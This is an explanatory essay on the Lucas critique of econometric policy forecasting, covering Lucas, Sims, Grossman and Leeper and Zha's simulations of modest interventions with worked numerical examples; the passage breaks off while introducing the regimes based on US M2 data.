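# Modest policy interventions and when the Lucas critique matters in practice

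## What Lucas argued about policy forecasts

The Lucas critique is an objection to a common way of forecasting what a government policy will do. A forecaster fits equations to past data, feeds a proposed policy into them and reads off the result. But the people whose behavior the data record were acting under one set of policy rules. If they come to expect different rules, they will act differently, and the fitted equations can fail just when someone wants to use them to choose a policy. The critique is named after the American economist Robert Lucas, who first presented it at a conference in spring 1973, according to Sargent (2024), in *Critique and consequence*, and published it three years later. It comes from macroeconomics, but the same difficulty faces anyone who projects a trend (in AI development, for instance) across a change in the rules under which the trend arose.

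In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticized the large statistical models of the economy that policy advisers then used. In these models, the economy's next state was a function of its present state, policy settings and random disturbances. Users estimated the function's parameters from historical data, held them fixed, and simulated different paths of taxes or money growth to see which turned out best. Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts, but claimed that this success had no bearing on policy evaluation, and that simulating alternative policies with such models could not, even in principle, give useful information about their actual consequences.

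Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained the point with American football, in which a team has four attempts, or downs, to move the ball far enough to keep it. His imaginary Houston team punts (kicks the ball away) on nearly every fourth down in its own territory, 100 percent of the time one week and 93 percent the next. Someone who knows nothing about the game can safely predict that Houston will keep doing so next week, even against a team it has never played. But if the league's commissioner then gives teams six downs instead of four, Houston's record becomes useless for predicting what it will do on fourth down, because no sensible team gives up the ball with two attempts left.

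### Actions, regimes and shocks

A policy action is one setting of a policy instrument at one time, such as this month's interest rate or a single order to halt the training of an AI model. A policy regime, or policy rule, is the lasting pattern, including its random part, by which policy responds to events. For example, Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, use a version of the Taylor rule, which summarizes how the US central bank sets interest rates. In their version, the bank adds 1.5 percentage points to its rate for each point by which inflation over the past year exceeds its target and subtracts 1.25 points for each point by which unemployment exceeds its target, with further terms for past values of the interest rate, inflation and unemployment.

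A policy shock is the part of an action that the regime's usual response to events does not explain. If the rule implies an interest rate of 5 percent and the central bank sets 5.5 percent, the shock is the extra half point. Nobody observes a shock directly, so a researcher has to assume a rule and treat whatever it doesn't explain as the shock. The choice of rule affects the results. When Stock and Watson assumed a rule that responds to past inflation and unemployment, they estimated that a surprise rise of one point in the interest rate raises unemployment by about 0.2 points, mostly in the third year. When they assumed a rule that responds to forecasts instead, the estimate was 0.5 points within a year.

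A reduced form is an estimated relationship that predicts outcomes without modelling the motives and expectations behind them. A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a set of linear equations that predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. Stock and Watson's example has three equations, which predict US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate from the values of all three in the previous four quarters. A basic VAR is a reduced form because none of its terms represents people's motives or expectations.

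### The argument, with numbers

Lucas argued that people base their decisions on the policy they expect. A firm about to build a plant, for example, cares less about today's taxes than about the taxes it will pay once the plant is running. Its expectations depend on the policy rule, since the rule determines future taxes. A coefficient linking today's behaviour to today's policy therefore also depends on the rule, and it changes when the rule does, even if tastes and technology stay the same.

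An invented case shows the arithmetic. A government pays a subsidy on the output of new plants, and x(t) is this year's subsidy, in percentage points above its usual level. A plant begun this year opens next year, so firms care about x(t+1). Let y(t) be the investment that they begin this year, in millions of dollars above its usual level:

y(t) = b × E[x(t+1)]

Here E[x(t+1)] is the subsidy that firms now expect for next year, and b measures how strongly they respond to it. The policy rule is

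x(t+1) = r × x(t) + shock

where the shocks average zero and nobody can predict them. A firm that knows this rule expects next year's subsidy to be r × x(t). Substituting that into the first equation gives

y(t) = b × r × x(t)

If b = 2 and r = 0.9, a forecaster who regresses investment on the current subsidy will find a coefficient of 1.8. This regression is a good reduced form and may fit for decades, but its fit does not show that 1.8 is the product of two numbers, one describing firms and the other describing the government.

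Now suppose the government adopts a rule under which subsidies fade faster, with r = 0.5, and firms understand this. With the subsidy at 10, the old equation predicts extra investment of 18 million. But firms now expect a subsidy of 5 next year, rather than the 9 they would have expected under the old rule, so they begin only 10 million. The true coefficient has fallen from 1.8 to 1.0, and the forecast is 80 percent too high. More data from the old rule would not have helped, because 1.8 was the correct coefficient under that rule. Lucas said explicitly that his criticism concerned the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it, and would hold even if the forecaster had estimated the first without error.

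The subsidy can instead jump while r stays at 0.9. Last year it was 10, so the rule implied a subsidy of 9 this year, but a budget deal sets it at 14, a shock of 5. If firms see no reason to think the government's habits have changed, they expect 12.6 next year and begin 25.2 million of extra investment. The forecaster multiplies 14 by 1.8 and also gets 25.2. Without the shock, extra investment would have been 16.2 million, so the budget deal has a large effect, and the old coefficient predicts all of it.

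In both cases, the government does something that firms did not foresee. The cases differ in whether firms revise their view of r, not in the size of the move. Economists who defend forecasts from past data build on the case of the shock. Christopher Sims argued that most policy changes follow a pattern people already expect, and Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, called an intervention "modest" if it does not much shift beliefs about the regime.

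Lucas thought it possible to forecast the effects of a new rule. In the example, the forecaster can estimate r = 0.9 from the subsidy's history and divide 1.8 by 0.9 to get b = 2. For a rule with r = 0.5, the prediction is then 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which is correct. In Lucas's general version, the policy rule has parameters λ and a random disturbance, and the behavioural parameters θ(λ) depend on the rule. The forecaster has to estimate the whole function θ(λ), whereas the older practice was to estimate a single value of θ and treat it as fixed.

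This remedy works only if firms' expectations match the actual rule, which is the hypothesis of rational expectations that Lucas took from the economist John Muth. Firms must also know that the rule has changed. If the government drifts to r = 0.5 through a series of unexplained decisions, firms will notice only gradually and may at first mistake the change for noise. Lucas expected the coefficient's path from the old value to the new one to be unpredictable then. For this reason, he preferred announced rules to case-by-case discretion. He claimed only that economists have some hope of predicting the effects of rules, not that rules give better results.

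### The investment tax credit

The investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill, is the closest of Lucas's own cases to this example. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such tax changes on investment, and their method implied that firms regard every change as permanent. Lucas objected that, as a tool against recessions, the credit depends on firms expecting it to end and therefore buying equipment sooner.

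Permanent and temporary credits affect a machine's resale value differently. Under a permanent credit, a firm gets a discount today, but its used machine is worth less next year because anyone else can then buy a new one at the same discount. The firm's net gain is one year's interest and depreciation on the credit. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent, which makes the gain 0.29 of the credit's value. If the credit instead expires after a year, the firm buys at a discount and the machine's resale price then goes back up.

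To illustrate the size of this effect, Lucas imagined a credit that switches on and off at random, with probabilities that firms know. If it stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one, switching it on raises the stock of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. In the extreme case, where the credit comes often and never lasts, the ratio is about 7. He acknowledged that a more realistic delay between wanting equipment and installing it would probably lower these figures somewhat. Although the figures are not estimated from data, an error even half that size would ruin a forecast.

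The figure of 4.5 measures the effect of a credit in an economy where firms already know that credits come and go in this way. Lucas pointed out that it does not measure the effect of moving from a regime with no credits to one with occasional credits. Under the second regime, firms hesitate to invest even in years without a credit, because a machine bought today may lose value if a credit arrives tomorrow. The effect of the same legislation on investment therefore depends on whether it continues a familiar pattern or begins a new one. The credit that Hall and Jorgenson studied was introduced in 1962, when it was a novelty, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work out what rule firms thought it followed.

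The famous example of the critique is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that this trade-off depends on unexpected inflation, so permanently higher inflation would give a government no lasting gain.

### What the critique leaves standing

Lucas called his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. He had noticed that forecasters ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and shifted an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors were all in the same direction. These habits make sense if the coefficients drift, and Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in the series they were trying to predict. A model with drifting coefficients can forecast the next quarter well and still be worthless as a guide to a policy's long-run results.

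Lucas argued that policy forecasts can fail even in the first few quarters. He called the hope that they, too, are safe until people catch up "both false and misleading". His counterexample was an income tax surcharge that the government declares to be temporary. Households understand immediately that this tax differs in kind from the old ones and that their long-run income has hardly changed, so they go on spending much as before. The share of after-tax income that they spend therefore jumps at once, and a forecast based on the old share is wrong in the first quarter.

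Lucas acknowledged that the idea had a long history. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace it to Ragnar Frisch, one of the founders of econometrics, and his notion of autonomy, which is roughly how well a relationship survives when other parts of the economy change. They also describe how the Keynesian model builders whom Lucas had attacked replied to him. Some objected more to his remedy than to his diagnosis. Lawrence Klein, for example, wanted to study empirically how people form expectations, whereas Lucas assumed that they form them rationally. Others tested whether changes in policy regime had shifted behaviour enough to explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and these economists generally looked for the explanation elsewhere. Replies of this second kind dispute how much the critique matters in a given episode, not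 its logic, and only data can settle that question. A quarter of a century after Lucas's paper, Stock and Watson still described the critique's practical importance for VAR policy analysis as a matter of debate.

Lucas concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models. In his equations, a change in policy means a change in λ, the parameters of the policy rule. The rule also has a random disturbance, and a large draw of that disturbance leaves θ(λ) unchanged, just as the budget deal left the coefficient at 1.8. Officials and legislators use the word "policy" for both, so on a quick reading his conclusion can seem to rule out forecasting the effects of any government decision. Lucas did not say in his paper how many of their decisions are of each type.

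## Sims's case that most policy changes follow a pattern people already expect

The American economist Christopher Sims thought that most policy decisions leave old coefficients usable. Sims (2007) recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that when he first made this case, many of his colleagues had concluded from the Lucas critique that choosing this month's monetary policy was a trivial or irrelevant problem. They thought economists should study only the choice of rules. Sims (1982) replied in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* that a policy action usually carries out a fixed or slowly changing rule. He called the critique "a cautionary footnote" to forecasting the effects of policies, and saw no reason in it to stop making such forecasts.

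### Rare shifts and frequent swings

Sims's first premise is that the permanent rule changes Lucas had in mind must be rare. This is nearly true by definition, because "if they occurred often they would not be permanent". Talk of permanent change is common, though. Groups that compete for control of policy all promise a new rule, and each would introduce one if it could hold power alone and permanently. Usually, one group gains influence, moves policy its way and later loses influence again. Sims's second premise is that the public understands these swings to be reversible, so he counted them as part of the existing regime.

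If both premises hold, policy over several decades looks to the public like the output of one fairly stable random process. This can be true even if every official has clear goals and a coherent view of the economy, because the outcome depends on bargaining among people and institutions whose influence shifts in ways that outsiders can only partly predict.

People already allow for the type and pattern of a policy action that comes out of this process, even if its date and size surprise them. They did the same in the past, so a reduced-form model fitted to past data already includes their usual response. Sims concluded that such a model can supply a conditional forecast, which states the policy path or regime it assumes, provided that the path resembles earlier ones.

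He applied this even to governments that say they are breaking with the past. Politicians propose permanent changes far more often than they achieve them, so the public will probably discount the speeches and treat the new course as one more disturbance to the old pattern. If the government holds to its course for many years, and no earlier government did so, the old model becomes a poor guide. But Sims expected it to be fairly reliable for the first two or three years. It would be unreliable even in the short run for Lucas's example of a temporary tax surcharge.

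A later paper, *Practical Policy Evaluation*, reaches a similar conclusion. It models a policymaker who faces a public that looks ahead and who is making one of a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter point. Under fairly weak conditions, regressions on past data can identify the policymaker's best response to the current state of the economy, as long as the choice stays within the existing equilibrium.

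### Two views of the money supply

Sims illustrated the political pendulum with an economy where policy consists only of setting the money stock and there are two views, A and B, of how to set it. Let s(t) be the political strength of view A, which ranges from 0 to 1. Policy is then

m(t) = s(t) × m_A + (1 − s(t)) × m_B

where m_A and m_B are the settings that the two camps favour.

A hypothetical example shows why a change of government need not upset a forecast. Suppose camp A wants the money supply to grow 2 percent a year, camp B wants 8 percent, and actual growth is an average of the two, weighted by each camp's strength. A's strength averages 0.5, which gives growth of 5 percent, and after a departure it tends to move halfway back to that average within a year. Now an election raises A's strength to 0.75. Money growth falls to 3.5 percent, and A's leaders say a new era has begun. People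 who have lived through earlier swings expect A's strength to fall to 0.625 next year and money growth to recover to 4.25 percent. They expected the same recovery each time growth fell to 3.5 percent in the past, so past data already show how they behave when they expect it.

Their expectation follows the formula

E[m(t+1)] = 5 + 0.5 × (m(t) − 5)

which has the same form as the subsidy rule in the earlier example, with r = 0.5. Here r measures how quickly the losing side recovers. A forecaster who treated each party's platform as a separate regime would see a change of regime after every election. For Sims, the alternation itself was the regime.

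Sims conceded that this works only if power moves back and forth during the period the data cover. If A's strength never rose above 0.1, money growth stayed between 7.4 and 8 percent, and a forecaster can learn very little from the data about an economy where A's strength is 0.9 and money grows by 2.6 percent. He acknowledged that Lucas's method might do better here, because an economist who knew how policy worked under B and made correct assumptions about people's behaviour might correctly predict what would happen under A. In Sims's view, the reduced form would still provide an accurate measure of its own uncertainty without depending on those assumptions. That is true only if the forecaster has allowed for enough kinds of error. A straight line fitted to growth rates between 7.4 and 8 percent also yields a prediction for 2.6 percent, but its margin of error will be too narrow if the true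 relationship bends.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, whose comments appeared with the paper, doubted that Sims could tell whether behaviour had been stable. Sims had estimated a VAR in which each coefficient could take a small random step every quarter, and he found that the coefficients moved slowly. Sachs pointed out that a policy rule that alternates between a Democratic and a Republican version never drifts far, so Sims could find little change with this method even if people altered their behaviour after each election. Stephen Goldfeld, the other commentator, suspected something similar. Sims also reported that doubling or halving the assumed speed of drift raised the variance of the model's prediction errors by only 3 or 4 percent, which suggests that his data could not determine the speed very precisely.

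Sachs wanted economists to test Lucas's theory directly, for instance by checking whether the switch from fixed to flexible exchange rates had changed other relationships as the theory predicted. He expected that wage setting would hardly respond to a change people thought was brief and reversible, but that currency traders would respond quickly even to that. In the discussion that followed, James Duesenberry added that many decisions barely depend on expected policy. He said a hot dog vendor at a ball game might pay a couple of dollars for a weather forecast, but almost nothing for a forecast of the money supply.

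### The peanut tax

Lucas wanted forecasters to separate people's underlying behaviour from the policy rule. Sims argued that they often do not need to, and used the example of a tax on peanuts. The effect of the tax depends on both supply and demand. But a government that wants to know how a tax increase will change the price of peanuts needs only the relationship between the tax and the price, which it can estimate from past tax changes without working out the supply or demand curve.

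Suppose that each extra cent on the price makes growers supply 1 more ton and buyers demand 3 fewer. A tax of one cent, collected from growers, then raises the price to buyers by 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter of a cent. Responses of 2 tons and 6 tons would give the same result. A regression of price on tax estimates the quarter-cent effect without identifying which pair of responses produced it, but that estimate is enough to predict how the tax changes the price. Similarly, someone who forecasts investment under an unchanged subsidy rule needs only the coefficient of 1.8, not the two numbers that produce it.

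How much the forecaster has to assume depends on the history of the tax. If the government has often changed it for reasons unrelated to peanuts, such as a general need for revenue, a simple regression is enough. If the tax has tended to move with national employment, the forecaster needs some outside knowledge to separate their effects. If nobody has ever taxed peanuts, the forecaster has no precedent to work from and has to return to something like Lucas's method, estimating supply and demand from other events, such as good and bad harvests, and relying on assumptions that are partly guesswork.

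Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had offered an example in which reduced forms lead a government badly astray. Unemployment depends on surprise inflation:

unemployment = a − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a = 6 and b = 0.5, and people have long expected zero inflation. The data then fit the simpler equation "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation". Advisers infer that permanent inflation of 4 percent will cut unemployment to 4 percent. It does, until people come to expect the inflation, and then unemployment returns to 6 percent. The advisers mistake this for bad luck, conclude that a has risen to 8, and recommend still more inflation. They stop only when they judge that the harm from extra inflation would outweigh the benefit of the fall in unemployment that their equation predicts. By then inflation is high and unemployment is no lower than before.

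Sims answered that the advisers had used a false reduced form. In this economy, people can learn about future inflation only from the past, so a correct equation must include past inflation. Once the government began to inflate, economists who tried adding it would soon notice that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. They would then give roughly the right advice without learning that expectations were the cause. This argument addresses the advisers' later mistakes well but their first one less well, because data from a period when people always expected zero inflation cannot show how expectations will change.

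Sims also argued that it isn't prudent to assume the public understands policy perfectly. In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who assumes his opponent knows his strategy will do at least as well as he expects. But a government doesn't gain when its citizens lose, so if they misunderstand its plan, the result may be much worse than a forecast that assumed they understood it.

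### Twelve small steps or one large one

Any statistical model becomes unreliable when used far outside the conditions that produced its data. Sims regarded the Lucas critique as a special case of this problem, and he credited the rational expectations school with showing that an unusual sequence of policy actions can be as far outside past experience as an action of unusual size.

Sims imagined a policy variable whose quarterly changes have a standard error of 3 percent and no serial correlation, so a rise in one quarter does not help predict the change in the next. A sudden change of 25 percent is obviously outside normal experience. He argued that twelve successive rises of 3 percent are also outside it, although each rise is ordinary. Either would affect how people predict policy and how uncertain they feel about it.

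The single jump of 25 percent is less probable than the run of twelve 3 percent rises. If quarterly changes follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard error of 3 percent, the jump is more than eight standard errors from the average. The twelve rises add up to 36 percent, ignoring compounding. The standard error of a twelve-quarter total is 3 × √12, or about 10.4 percent, so the total is roughly 3.5 standard errors from zero. People would notice the run long before it ended, because after a year the total would be 12 percent, already two standard errors from zero. In a country where increases had usually come in runs of three years, the same twelve rises would not be unusual.

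Sims applied this kind of check to the forecast that the Reagan administration published in early 1982. His VAR had six quarterly variables: the money stock, a short-term interest rate, output, prices, federal spending and federal revenue. He compared the model's own forecast with the administration's, then asked what the model would predict if the administration's plans for money, interest rates and the budget came true.

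| Forecast for 1982 / 1983, percent | Money growth | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's VAR | 9.3 / 8.8 | 8.7 / 8.2 | 2.8 / 4.1 |
| Administration | 4.6 / 4.3 | 7.2 / 5.5 | 3.0 / 5.2 |
| Sims's VAR, given the administration's policy path | 4.6 / 4.3 | 6.7 / 5.7 | −1.0 / 0.4 |

Sims next calculated the smallest set of disturbances that would move the VAR's forecast to the administration's. Each was smaller than two standard deviations, so no single quarter looked unusual. But the disturbances to output were all positive, and he put the chance of four positive disturbances in a row, each at least as large as required, at about 0.3 percent.

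Charles Schultze objected that this exercise begged the question. The administration claimed to have changed how policy was made, and a model that assumed the old way could not be used to judge how likely the administration's forecast was if that claim was true. Sachs remarked that Sims had shown only that the forecast looked different from the past, which was what the administration had been saying. Goldfeld objected more narrowly that the revenue equation contained no tax rates, so the model treated the effects of tax cuts as improbable even though Congress had already passed them.

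Sims accepted that several years of slow money growth would be unusual enough to cast doubt on his model's predictions, so he considered how they might need correcting. If people believed the plan to slow money growth, inflation and interest rates might fall together without a recession. But people tend to hold more money when interest rates are low, so each dollar would change hands less often, while the administration's figures required each dollar to finance about 6 percent more spending every year. Even the theory most favourable to the plan therefore did not support the forecast. This is a persuasive criticism of the administration's figures, though it rests on economic reasoning about an untried policy as well as on the VAR.

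### Separating policy from the response to it

The peanut regression works only if the tax changed for reasons unrelated to peanuts. If the government cut the tax whenever the harvest failed, low taxes would coincide with high prices, and tax cuts could appear to make peanuts more expensive. Sims thought the same problem affected estimates of monetary policy, including those built on rational expectations. In his view, the one distinction a model must get right is between how officials set policy and how the public responds to it.

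Sims compared money to the share price of a single company. Investors bid the price up when they foresee a boom, so it can help predict national output, but nobody thinks it drives output. The money stock could behave the same way. If people want more money when they expect to be richer, and the central bank supplies it, money will rise before output does even though policy didn't cause the rise in output.

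Sims's estimates gave some reason for concern. In a vector autoregression with only money, prices and output, surprise movements in money accounted for 41 percent of the variance of errors in forecasting output six quarters ahead. When he added the interest rate and the federal budget, that share fell to 15 percent. He thought the central bank might control interest rates while money mostly followed demand, but he said the data allowed other interpretations.

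Sachs thought the weakest part of the case was its use of a VAR to measure the effects of policy, which requires assuming that policy surprises are unrelated to other disturbances in the economy. He found that hard to accept because officials set policy deliberately. He cited a paradox from earlier work by Goldfeld and Alan Blinder: the better a central bank stabilizes the economy, the smaller the effect of money on income in a regression. If a bank offset every shock perfectly, its policy would change a great deal while income hardly moved, so the policy would appear to have no effect.

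Unlike Lucas's objection, this one applies even if the regime never changes, because the forecaster may have misjudged the effects of policy under that regime. Sims returned to it in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?* (1986). According to the summary in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Quarterly Review*, which published the article, he argued that every model used for decisions needs some uncertain assumptions to separate the effects of alternative choices. A VAR has the advantage of letting the forecaster measure this uncertainty. He then demonstrated a way to separate the effects in a small model of monetary policy.

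### Regimes as random events

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon found a problem with the method that Lucas and Sargent recommended. Grossman (1984) explains their argument in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. Under this method, the economist assumes that people know the current rule and behave as if it will last forever, then changes the rule and calculates the result. But if rules can change, rational people would already have allowed for that. If they were right to ignore the possibility, the economist is calculating the effects of an event that cannot occur. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon therefore built a model in which people know which regimes are possible and the probability of moving from one to another.

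Sargent admitted the contradiction but kept the method. He worried that if a model assigns probabilities to all future rules, the policymaker has no freedom, and so economists have nobody to advise.

Grossman traced the trouble to a confusion between two questions. One asks how things would be if a different rule had always been in force, and the other asks what will happen if the rule changes now. In his example, the number of students who begin engineering falls when the current cost of studying rises. It goes up when they expect the cost to be higher next year, since waiting then becomes less attractive:

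graduates next year = a₀ + a₁ × expected cost next year − a₂ × cost this year + chance

As an invented example, let a₁ be 2 and a₂ be 3, with graduates in hundreds and costs in thousands of dollars. If the cost had always been $1,000 higher, current and expected costs would both be higher by the full amount, and there would be 100 fewer graduates each year (3 − 2 = 1 hundred). Now suppose the normal cost shifts from time to time, and half of any shift remains a year later. When the normal cost rises by $1,000, students expect it to be only $500 above its old level the next year, so the number of graduates falls by 200 (3 − (2 × 0.5) = 2 hundred). This is twice the first decline, and the two would be equal only if shifts never faded.

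Someone who can observe past shifts in the normal cost can forecast the second result with an ordinary regression, without knowing a₁. a₁ is needed only to work out what would have happened if the rule had always been different. Grossman thus gives Sims's position some support from within rational expectations theory. If regimes change repeatedly, and people know roughly how often and for how long, the changes are part of the process that produced the data.

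Sims's argument can hold even if policy rules are less steady than he believed. Davig, Leeper and Chung (2004), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Switching*, cite growing evidence that US policy has responded to events in substantially different ways in different periods. In their model, monetary and fiscal regimes switch at random, and people always consider the chance that the present regime will end when they make decisions. Even so, a forecaster needs a record with enough switches to learn how people respond to them.

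The contradiction also doesn't rule out a completely unforeseen change of rule. It arises because the people in the model know everything about policy except that it can change. Real people know less, and a government can do something none of them had considered. When that happens, Sims's method has no precedent to use, and Lucas's method doesn't help until people have understood the new rule.

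## How an intervention changes beliefs, and the test for a modest one

In Leeper and Zha's model, people know which policy rules are possible and how long each tends to last, but not which one is in force, so they infer it from what the central bank does. They know less than Lucas assumed, but more than people who have never considered a change of rule. The Lucas critique then becomes a matter of degree, because the model shows how far an action shifts people's beliefs and how far off the forecast will be as a result.

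### Two rules for the money supply

Policy in the model is a single number, the monthly growth rate of the money supply, g(t):

g(t) = μ + ρ × g(t−1) + σ × ε(t)

Here ρ is the share of last month's growth that carries over into this month, ε(t) is a policy shock drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ converts that shock into money growth. A regime is a set of values for μ, ρ and σ. Leeper and Zha begin with two regimes that differ sharply:

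Regime 1: g(t) = 0.0005 + 0.800 × g(t−1) + 0.0015 × ε(t)

Regime 2: g(t) = 0.0007 + 0.932 × g(t−1) + 0.0015 × ε(t)

Average money growth is μ ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 0.25 percent a month (about 3 percent a year) under Regime 1 and 1.03 percent a month (about 13 percent a year) under Regime 2. The regimes alternate at random. Regime 1 has about a 1 in 360 chance of ending in any month, so it lasts 30 years on average. Regime 2 has about a 1 in 120 chance, so it lasts 10 years on average. People see money growth every month but never see the regime.

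They care about it because firms set prices with future money in mind. Changing prices is costly, so firms do it gradually:

p(t) = α × p(t−1) + (1 − α) × M(t)

M(t) = (1 − αβ) × E[m(t) + αβ × m(t+1) + (αβ)² × m(t+2) + …]

y(t) = m(t) − p(t)

The price level p, output y and the money stock m are in logarithms, so small changes in them are roughly percentage changes. M(t) is a weighted average of the money stock that firms expected, one month earlier, for this month and every later month. With α = 0.9 and a monthly discount factor β = 0.997, prices close a tenth of the gap to M each month, and the weights in M shrink by about a tenth for each month further ahead. Output rises if the central bank adds money and prices lag behind, but it falls back if firms expect a lot more money to follow, because they then raise prices early.

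Leeper and Zha chose α = 0.9 to give expectations a potentially large role, so the Lucas critique could well matter in their model. At α = 0, prices adjust immediately and only unexpected changes in money affect output. As α approaches 1, prices hardly move, and whether people expected the change in money stops mattering.

### Direct effects and expectations-formation effects

Suppose a central bank adviser has to forecast the effects of an intervention, meaning a sequence of policy shocks lasting K months. The economy is nonlinear because people's behaviour changes with their beliefs. Leeper and Zha assume that the adviser can't model this and instead has a VAR estimated on a period when policy stayed in Regime 1. A VAR fitted to both regimes wouldn't help, because it would mix two kinds of behaviour without describing either.

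Let C(s) be the effect that a shock of one standard deviation has on some variable after s months, as long as the regime stays fixed. For output, C(s) rises to a little over 0.3 percent after seven months and then fades. For prices, it climbs smoothly to a permanent level. The direct effect of the whole intervention after K months adds up the effects of its shocks:

direct effect = C(0) × ε(T+K) + C(1) × ε(T+K−1) + … + C(K−1) × ε(T+1)

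where T is the month before the intervention begins. The total effect is what the same shocks do when people can also change their minds about the regime. Both are measured from the same baseline, a forecast for Regime 1 with no intervention, and the difference between them is the part that Lucas was worried about:

expectations-formation effect = total effect − direct effect

Direct effects already include some changes in expectations. After a burst of money growth under Regime 1, people expect growth to stay high for a few months because ρ is 0.8, and past data record how they behave when they expect that. An expectations-formation effect occurs only when people revise their view of the regime. In the earlier subsidy example, the budget deal raised investment by 9 million, all of it a direct effect because firms did not revise r.

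Leeper and Zha judge the size of expectations-formation effects against the usual variation in direct effects. Comparing them with the direct effect of the same intervention would mislead when both are tiny, because the ratio could be large even if neither effect made a practical difference to the forecast.

### One month of learning, then forty-eight

People in the model update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Let q be the probability they give to Regime 1 before seeing this month's money growth, and let L1 and L2 be the likelihoods of the observed growth under Regimes 1 and 2. Their new belief in Regime 1 is

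L1 × q ÷ (L1 × q + L2 × (1 − q))

To see how much one month can teach them, start from Regime 1's average growth of 0.25 percent and add a shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation. Growth comes out at 0.35 percent. People would have expected 0.25 percent under Regime 1 and 0.303 percent under Regime 2, so the observation is 0.67 standard deviations from one prediction and 0.31 from the other. Since σ is the same in both regimes, the likelihood ratio is

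L2 ÷ L1 = exp[(0.67² − 0.31²) ÷ 2] ≈ 1.2

The month's evidence therefore favours Regime 2 by only about 1.2 to 1. If people began with a belief of 0.98 in Regime 1, the chance that the regime has just switched lowers this to 0.977, and the new evidence lowers it to 0.973, which is too small a change to make anyone revise a price list.

If the central bank repeats the same shock every month, each month is again weak evidence, with a ratio between about 1.19 and 1.25. But the ratios multiply, and 1.2 to the 48th power is more than 6,000. When the formula is applied month by month, belief in Regime 1 is still about 0.71 after a year. It drops below one half in the seventeenth month and to about 0.18 after two years. After four years it is 0.04, the figure Leeper and Zha report. It barely falls any further, because people always allow for the 1 in 120 chance that Regime 2 has just ended.

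Monthly shocks of two-thirds of a standard deviation raise money growth to about 9 percent a year. Reaching Regime 2's average of 13 percent would take shocks of about one standard deviation every month. But 9 percent is closer to 13 than to Regime 1's average of 3, so after enough months people conclude that Regime 2 is in place.

### Same total, different timing

This slow push is case A in Leeper and Zha's simulations. Case B has the same cumulative size, 32 standard deviations, but delivers it in four monthly shocks of 8. Case C halves the shocks of case A. Case D repeats case A, except that Regime 2 usually lasts only one year. Leeper and Zha then rerun cases A and B with two regimes that are much closer together. The table gives the effects after four years, in units of the usual standard deviation of direct effects.

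| Regimes and case | Monthly policy shocks | Direct effect on prices / output | Expectations-formation effect on prices / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart, A | 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 / 3.45 | 0.86 / −3.50 |
| Far apart, B | 8 for 4 months, then 0 | 5.34 / 0.22 | 0.04 / −0.17 |
| Far apart, C | 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 / 1.61 | 0.16 / −0.63 |
| Far apart, D | As in A, but Regime 2 lasts 1 year on average | 4.53 / 3.45 | 0.30 / −1.20 |
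| Close, A | 2/3 for 48 months | 4.54 / 3.32 | 0.02 / −0.06 |
| Close, B | 8 for 4 months, then 0 | 5.55 / 0.19 | 0.01 / −0.05 |

In case A with the regimes far apart, the total effect on output after four years is about zero, although the adviser's VAR predicts a boom of 3.45 standard deviations. Firms come to expect rapid money growth and raise prices ahead of it, which lowers output by 3.50 standard deviations and offsets the boom.

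Output is money minus prices, and the intervention fixes the path of money, so whatever firms add to prices lowers output by the same percentage. The errors for prices and output are therefore the same size, nearly 4 percent. The figure for prices, 0.86, is still much smaller than the one for output because, over four years, policy shocks normally move prices about four times as much as they move output.

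In case B the public is misled sooner, but only briefly. By the fourth month money is growing by 3.8 percent a month, far above anything normal in either regime, and people are almost certain that Regime 2 has begun. Once the shocks stop, growth in the fifth month should be about 3.6 percent under Regime 2, where high growth fades slowly, and 3.1 percent under Regime 1. It turns out to be 3.1 percent. The two predictions are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so one month's data raises the probability people assign to Regime 1 from near zero to about 0.78. A month later it is above 0.99. (These monthly figures again come from the updating formula.) Firms have had little time to act on their mistake, and after four years the expectations-formation effect on output is −0.17, about a twentieth of its size in case A.

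The adviser's forecast is therefore inaccurate at different times in the two cases. In case A it is good for the first months and gets worse as beliefs change, which is roughly what Sims expected of a government that sticks to an unprecedented policy. In case B it is poor at first, when the expectations-formation effect on prices is nearly as large as the direct effect, but improves later. Leeper and Zha conclude that policymakers who look two or more years ahead could rely on the VAR in case B, while those concerned with the next few months might give it less weight.

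The size of the shocks matters even when they persist. In case C, where they are half as large as in A, the expectations-formation effect on output is less than a fifth as large. People can more easily attribute a shock of one-third to chance. Once growth has settled at its new level, each month's data favour Regime 2 by only about 1.03 to 1, compared with 1.24 to 1 in case A, and after four years people still give Regime 1 a probability of about three-quarters.

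Case D shows that the effect of an intervention depends on how long people expect rapid money growth to last. The central bank does the same thing as in case A, but people know that spells of rapid money growth usually end within a year or so. Four years of fairly rapid growth then look less like Regime 2, and belief in Regime 1 falls only to 0.38. People who do suspect Regime 2 also expect it to end soon, so they have less reason to raise prices. The expectations-formation effect on output shrinks from −3.50 to −1.20, much as we would expect from Sims's argument about reversible political swings.

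### When the regimes are close together

Leeper and Zha based the closer pair of regimes loosely on US data for M2, a broad measure of money. They fitted one rule to 1972–1982, when M2 grew fast, and another to the years before and after:

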